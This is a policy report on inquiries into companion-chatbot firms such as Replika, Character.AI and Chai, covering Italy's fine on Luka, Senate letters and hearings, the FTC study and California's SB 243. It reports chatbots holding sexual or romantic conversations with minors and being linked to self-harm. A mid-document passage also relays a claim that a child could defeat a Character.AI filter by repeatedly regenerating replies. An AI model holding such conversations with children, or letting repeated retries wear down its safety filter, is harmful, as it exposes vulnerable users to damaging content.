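Luka told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, in May 2023 that Replika's minimum age was 18. In February 2023, the app's terms of service had banned children under 13 but had let older teenagers join with a parent's permission, while the app stores rated it 17+. Luka also claimed that the app had an age gate before the Italian order, which contradicts the authority's findings. By February 2024, the privacy policy stated that the service was only for adults.

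Luka's rule against minors using Replika did help it legally. The Garante had accused Luka of breaking the rules on children's consent to the use of their data, but dropped that charge because Replika was not offered to minors. Luka therefore did not need a legal basis for handling data it was not supposed to have. But the Garante held Luka responsible for failing to enforce the rule. It found that a company that excludes minors must take suitable steps to keep them out, even without an agreed European standard for age checks.

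An adults-only rule can make things worse for a child who gets around it. Character.AI allowed teenagers in 2025, so it had a reason to build a separate model for them and send reports to their parents. Luka had no such reason, and a 15-year-old posing as an adult on Replika gets the product meant for adults. Luka argued that its paid romantic version added a further check by requiring payment card details, but this has the same weakness as Chai's paywall.

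The adults-only rule also obscures how many minors use Replika. California's attorney general could count minors' accounts on Character.AI because the company had let minors register as minors. On an app where every user has claimed to be an adult, the same count would be close to zero however many children used it. Luka could therefore have truthfully told the senators that it did not allow minors without helping them learn how many were using Replika or what happened to them.

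### The fine, the appeal and a second inquiry

In its press release *AI*, the Garante announced a €5 million fine against Replika's developer, Luka, on 19 May 2025. Replika did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Luka had also neither replied nor requested a hearing when the authority notified it of the charges in February 2024.

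The fine was for breaches of data protection law as of 2 February 2023: missing age checks, an inadequate privacy policy, and failure to identify a legal basis for using people's data. The authority did not rule on whether the chatbot had harmed anyone, though it cited reports of self-harm linked to its use as a sign of how serious the breaches were. It gave Luka 30 days to fix the remaining faults in its age checks and privacy policy, and 60 days to report back. Both documents predate those deadlines, so they do not show whether Luka complied.

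Luka has since challenged the decision in court, and the appeal is pending, according to a note that was still on the press release in May 2026. The amount of the fine is blanked out in the published copy of the decision.

The Garante opened a second inquiry when it announced the fine, into how Luka develops and trains the model behind Replika. It asked what kinds of personal data Luka uses, how it assesses the risks, and whether it anonymises the data. These questions largely overlap with the senators' second question, and the inquiry could test Luka's claim that the snippets are no longer personal data. The Garante does not appear to have published a result.

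## What the senators and other authorities did next

Padilla and Welch kept working on chatbot safety after April 2025, but neither appears to have said publicly whether the three companies replied. Most of their later work concerned Meta and OpenAI. Other officials questioned Character Technologies repeatedly and Luka occasionally, but largely ignored Chai.

### Welch and the September 2025 hearing

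In August 2025 Welch was one of ten senators who wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, after reports that company policy had let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. The group asked how Meta had developed its policies and wanted answers by 1 September, according to *Schatz Leads Bipartisan Group Of 10 Senators In Pressing Meta For Safeguards*, from Senator Schatz's office.

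On 16 September a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on chatbots and children. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the official record, lists Welch as present, though he was not a member of the subcommittee, and does not list Padilla. Three parents testified. Two of them, Megan Garcia and a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe, had sued Character Technologies. Doe's account matches the case of J.F. The third was Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son, Adam, had died after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, said he had invited company executives but none had come.

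Welch missed the testimony and asked no questions. He thanked the parents, praised colleagues' work on online safety and told the families they spoke for the parents of Vermont. He did not mention the April letters or any reply to them.

He had an obvious opening to do so, because Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who spoke just before him, had complained about Meta's response to a different letter from April 2025. She and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had written about reports that Meta's chatbots held sexual conversations with minors. "We didn't get anything from them worth anything," she said. She read out her office telephone number for Zuckerberg and raised the possibility of a subpoena. It is unclear why Welch didn't mention his own letters. The companies may have satisfied him in private, or he may have heard nothing and preferred to spend his few minutes on the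 parents.

Senators could also send the witnesses written questions afterwards, as Padilla had done after the February hearing. Cory Booker wrote to all five witnesses, Adam Schiff to three and Chris Coons to two. The published documents include no questions from Padilla or Welch and no reference to the April letters.

Some of the answers are still relevant to what the two senators had asked. Coons asked how willing AI developers were to help outside researchers. Torney (2025), who runs the AI programmes at Common Sense Media, answered for the organisation in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*. He put Character.AI and Replika in the group with "low levels of cooperation", along with Meta, TikTok and others, and did not rate Chai. This is one organisation's experience, and a group that publishes harsh reviews and lobbies for tighter laws may get less help than a friendlier one. But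 it is the best public evidence of how two of the three companies respond when someone with no legal power asks them about safety.

Torney also said companies should publish error rates for content filters by age group, the accuracy of age checks, and how often users heed warnings and how often they get around them. The senators' first question would have covered much of this data.

In her answers to Booker, Garcia (2025) wrote that she believed a child could defeat one Character.AI filter by repeatedly pressing return after it blocked a reply, until the chatbot produced a harmful one that got through. Doe (2025) gave the same account in the same words, and the same two lawyers signed both sets of answers, so the two accounts amount to one claim by people suing the company. At the hearing, Garcia said that Character Technologies used her son's data to train its products. If true, that would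 answer part of the senators' second question. She said the company had withheld his last messages from her, calling them confidential trade secrets.

Doe's case shows how slowly a lawsuit can bring out such information. Character Technologies argued that her son had agreed at 15 to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The arbitrator decided ten months after the family sued that the agreement did not bind him.

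### Padilla's letter to the Federal Trade Commission

On 21 October 2025 Padilla and Schiff, California's other senator, wrote to Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had started a study of companion chatbots the month before, and the senators wanted it to cover more of the risks to children. In the letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2025) has posted in full, they urged the FTC to:

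- evaluate whether leading AI companies had tested ways of detecting and responding to a user in crisis, particularly a child
- assess whether parents had adequate information and supervision tools
- make companies disclose the limits of their safeguards and report failures to independent bodies, including the FTC
- investigate whether companies promoted chatbots to young people as companions and designed them to prolong harmful conversations
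- assess whether chatbots exposed minors to sexual exploitation, grooming or explicit content
- examine how design choices meant to increase engagement could make harm worse
- penalise companies that failed to protect minors.

They also wanted the FTC to collect aggregated data from companies on heavy users, especially teenagers, whom the companies' own systems had flagged for self-harm and who had then abruptly stopped using the service. The senators did not explain why, but presumably they were looking for deaths that nobody had connected to a chatbot. Adam Raine's case, which they described at length, may have suggested the idea. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) wrote that the family believed OpenAI's systems had flagged Adam's chats internally and that the company had not contacted them.

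The count would include many people who had come to no harm, such as teenagers who lost interest in the app or had their phones taken away by their parents, and users who opened new accounts. Someone would have to follow up individual cases to find any deaths. Even so, the request was much closer to asking how many users had died than anything in the April letters. Character Technologies might have been able to produce such a count, since it gave risk scores to users it flagged.

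Padilla and Schiff asked for a briefing by 31 October, which was ten days away and fell during a federal government shutdown. Such briefings are normally private. The senators did not cite the April letters or anything the three companies had said in reply. Their footnotes include press reports about Character.AI, but they did not mention Chai or Replika. If Padilla had received detailed answers in the spring, he would probably have used them here, so their absence is weak evidence that he had not. He could also have promised confidentiality or found the ChatGPT case more persuasive.

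Unlike the two senators, the FTC could compel companies to answer. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows it to order a company to file a report without first accusing the company of anything, and to go to court if the company refuses. In September 2025 it sent these orders to Character Technologies, Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Chai or Luka. Torney told Schiff that the orders required companies to explain how they limit harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement.

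Torney wanted the FTC to publish the results, and he cautioned that the study would not necessarily lead to enforcement. These studies can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

### Other officials' letters

On 25 August 2025, forty-four attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to all three companies and to larger firms such as Google, Meta and OpenAI (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," but asked no questions and set no deadline. Attorneys general can investigate and sue without waiting for Congress, and one signatory, Russell Coleman of Kentucky, sued Character Technologies less than five months later.

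Two days after the September hearing, Hawley wrote to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. He gave them until 17 October to hand over all communications about their chatbot policies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). CADE's *Senate expands AI chatbot probe* (2025) describes the material he wanted as internal safety records. The letters were not subpoenas, but Hawley, as a subcommittee chairman, was much better placed than a senator in the minority to get one if a company refused.

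Around 1 October, Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate's health committee, and another senior Republican wrote to Character.AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet. Bloomberg Law's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025) reports that they asked about age verification, content restrictions, human auditing and the reporting of safety incidents. In the letter to Anthropic, Cassidy (2025) asked first about age verification, which Padilla and Welch had not raised, and requested answers by 15 October. Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s two weeks after that deadline, but no public evidence connects the decision to these requests.

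On 16 December 2025, Senators Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote with two colleagues to eight companies, including Luka and Character.AI. They sought commitments more than answers to questions. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Britt's office, lists timely and consistent safety disclosures when companies release models, and long-term research into how chatbots affect users' emotional and psychological wellbeing.

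In letters dated 29 July 2026 (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), Democratic senators Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to nine companies, again including Luka and Character Technologies. They were mainly concerned with older people, people with disabilities and people in crisis, but most of their questions apply equally to children. They asked what safety tests the companies run, whether independent researchers can get data, and how the companies track harm, including hospitalisations and deaths (Senator Kelly's office, *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*).

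No reply to the senators from any of the three companies appears to be public. The table shows which companies received each inquiry and whether they had to answer.

| Inquiry | Character Technologies | Chai | Luka | Did they have to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and Welch, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 44 attorneys general, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No questions asked |
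| FTC, September 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hawley, September 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cassidy and a colleague, around October 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Britt and Schatz, December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kelly and Gillibrand, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Chai's absence from most of these lists is odd, given the 2023 Belgian case. The most likely explanation is that the senators wrote to the companies they had heard of. After April 2025, Chai gave detailed answers to Australia's regulator but not to anyone in Washington.

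### Federal bills

The main federal bill on children and companion chatbots is the GUARD Act, which Hawley and a bipartisan group of senators unveiled on 28 October 2025. Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025) reports that it would require age verification and ban AI companions for children. It would also stop chatbots from drawing children into sexually explicit conversations or encouraging them to harm themselves or others. The first backers included Britt but not Padilla or Welch, though either may have signed on since.

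A Senate committee later approved the bill unanimously, according to Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*. Padilla and Welch both sit on the Judiciary Committee, which handled the bill, so neither voted against it there. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Welch said at the September hearing that he and Blackburn had begun work on a version of the Kids Online Safety Act when both were in the House of Representatives. The bill would make online platforms take more responsibility for harm to children. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. It was written with social media in mind, but Blumenthal suggested at the hearing that senators could add measures on chatbots.

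The GUARD Act would control who can use companion chatbots and what the chatbots can do, but the public would learn little from it about how well a company's safeguards work. Two other proposals might reveal more. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, told the hearing that his AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm caused by their systems, and lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents. Coons said he was developing a bill, modelled on one he had written for social media, to help independent researchers study AI companies' products. In *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein*, Prinstein (2025) told Coons on behalf of the American Psychological Association that researchers would need anonymised conversations and access to training data, or at least a detailed account of it.

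### What California now requires

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its author is Steve Padilla, a state senator who is easy to confuse with U.S. Senator Alex Padilla. BET's story about the April letters mentioned both men and the state bill.

The law requires any company that offers a companion chatbot in California to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, the company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish the protocol's details on its website. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from showing the minor sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of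 at least $1,000 per violation.

From 1 July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. Chai, Luka and whoever owns Character.AI by then will have to supply figures like those Padilla and Welch could only request.

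The referral count will cover only a small part of the senators' first question. If a company reported 50,000 referrals, that number would not show how many users in crisis got none. Companies also do not have to break the count down by age. The extra protections for minors depend on a company knowing a user's age, so they may do little on Replika, whose rules allow only adults.

The senators' other three questions were about training data, the number of safety staff and the wellbeing of those staff. SB 243 does not require companies to disclose any of this. Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. This covers part of the second question, on training data, but not how the data affects what a child is likely to see.

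### Subpoenas after January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Padilla and Welch could then ask a Democratic committee chair to seek a subpoena, which a Democratic majority could approve without Republican votes. Some Republicans might support it anyway, given how Hawley and Blackburn spoke about these companies at the hearing.

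A committee could subpoena the test results, training data descriptions and staffing figures that the senators requested in 2025. It could easily reach Chai and Luka, which are both in the San Francisco Bay Area. Getting the information from Character.AI would be more complicated. If the bankruptcy court approves the sale, a new owner will run the platform, the old company may still hold some of the records, and most of the people who could explain them will be working for Disney.
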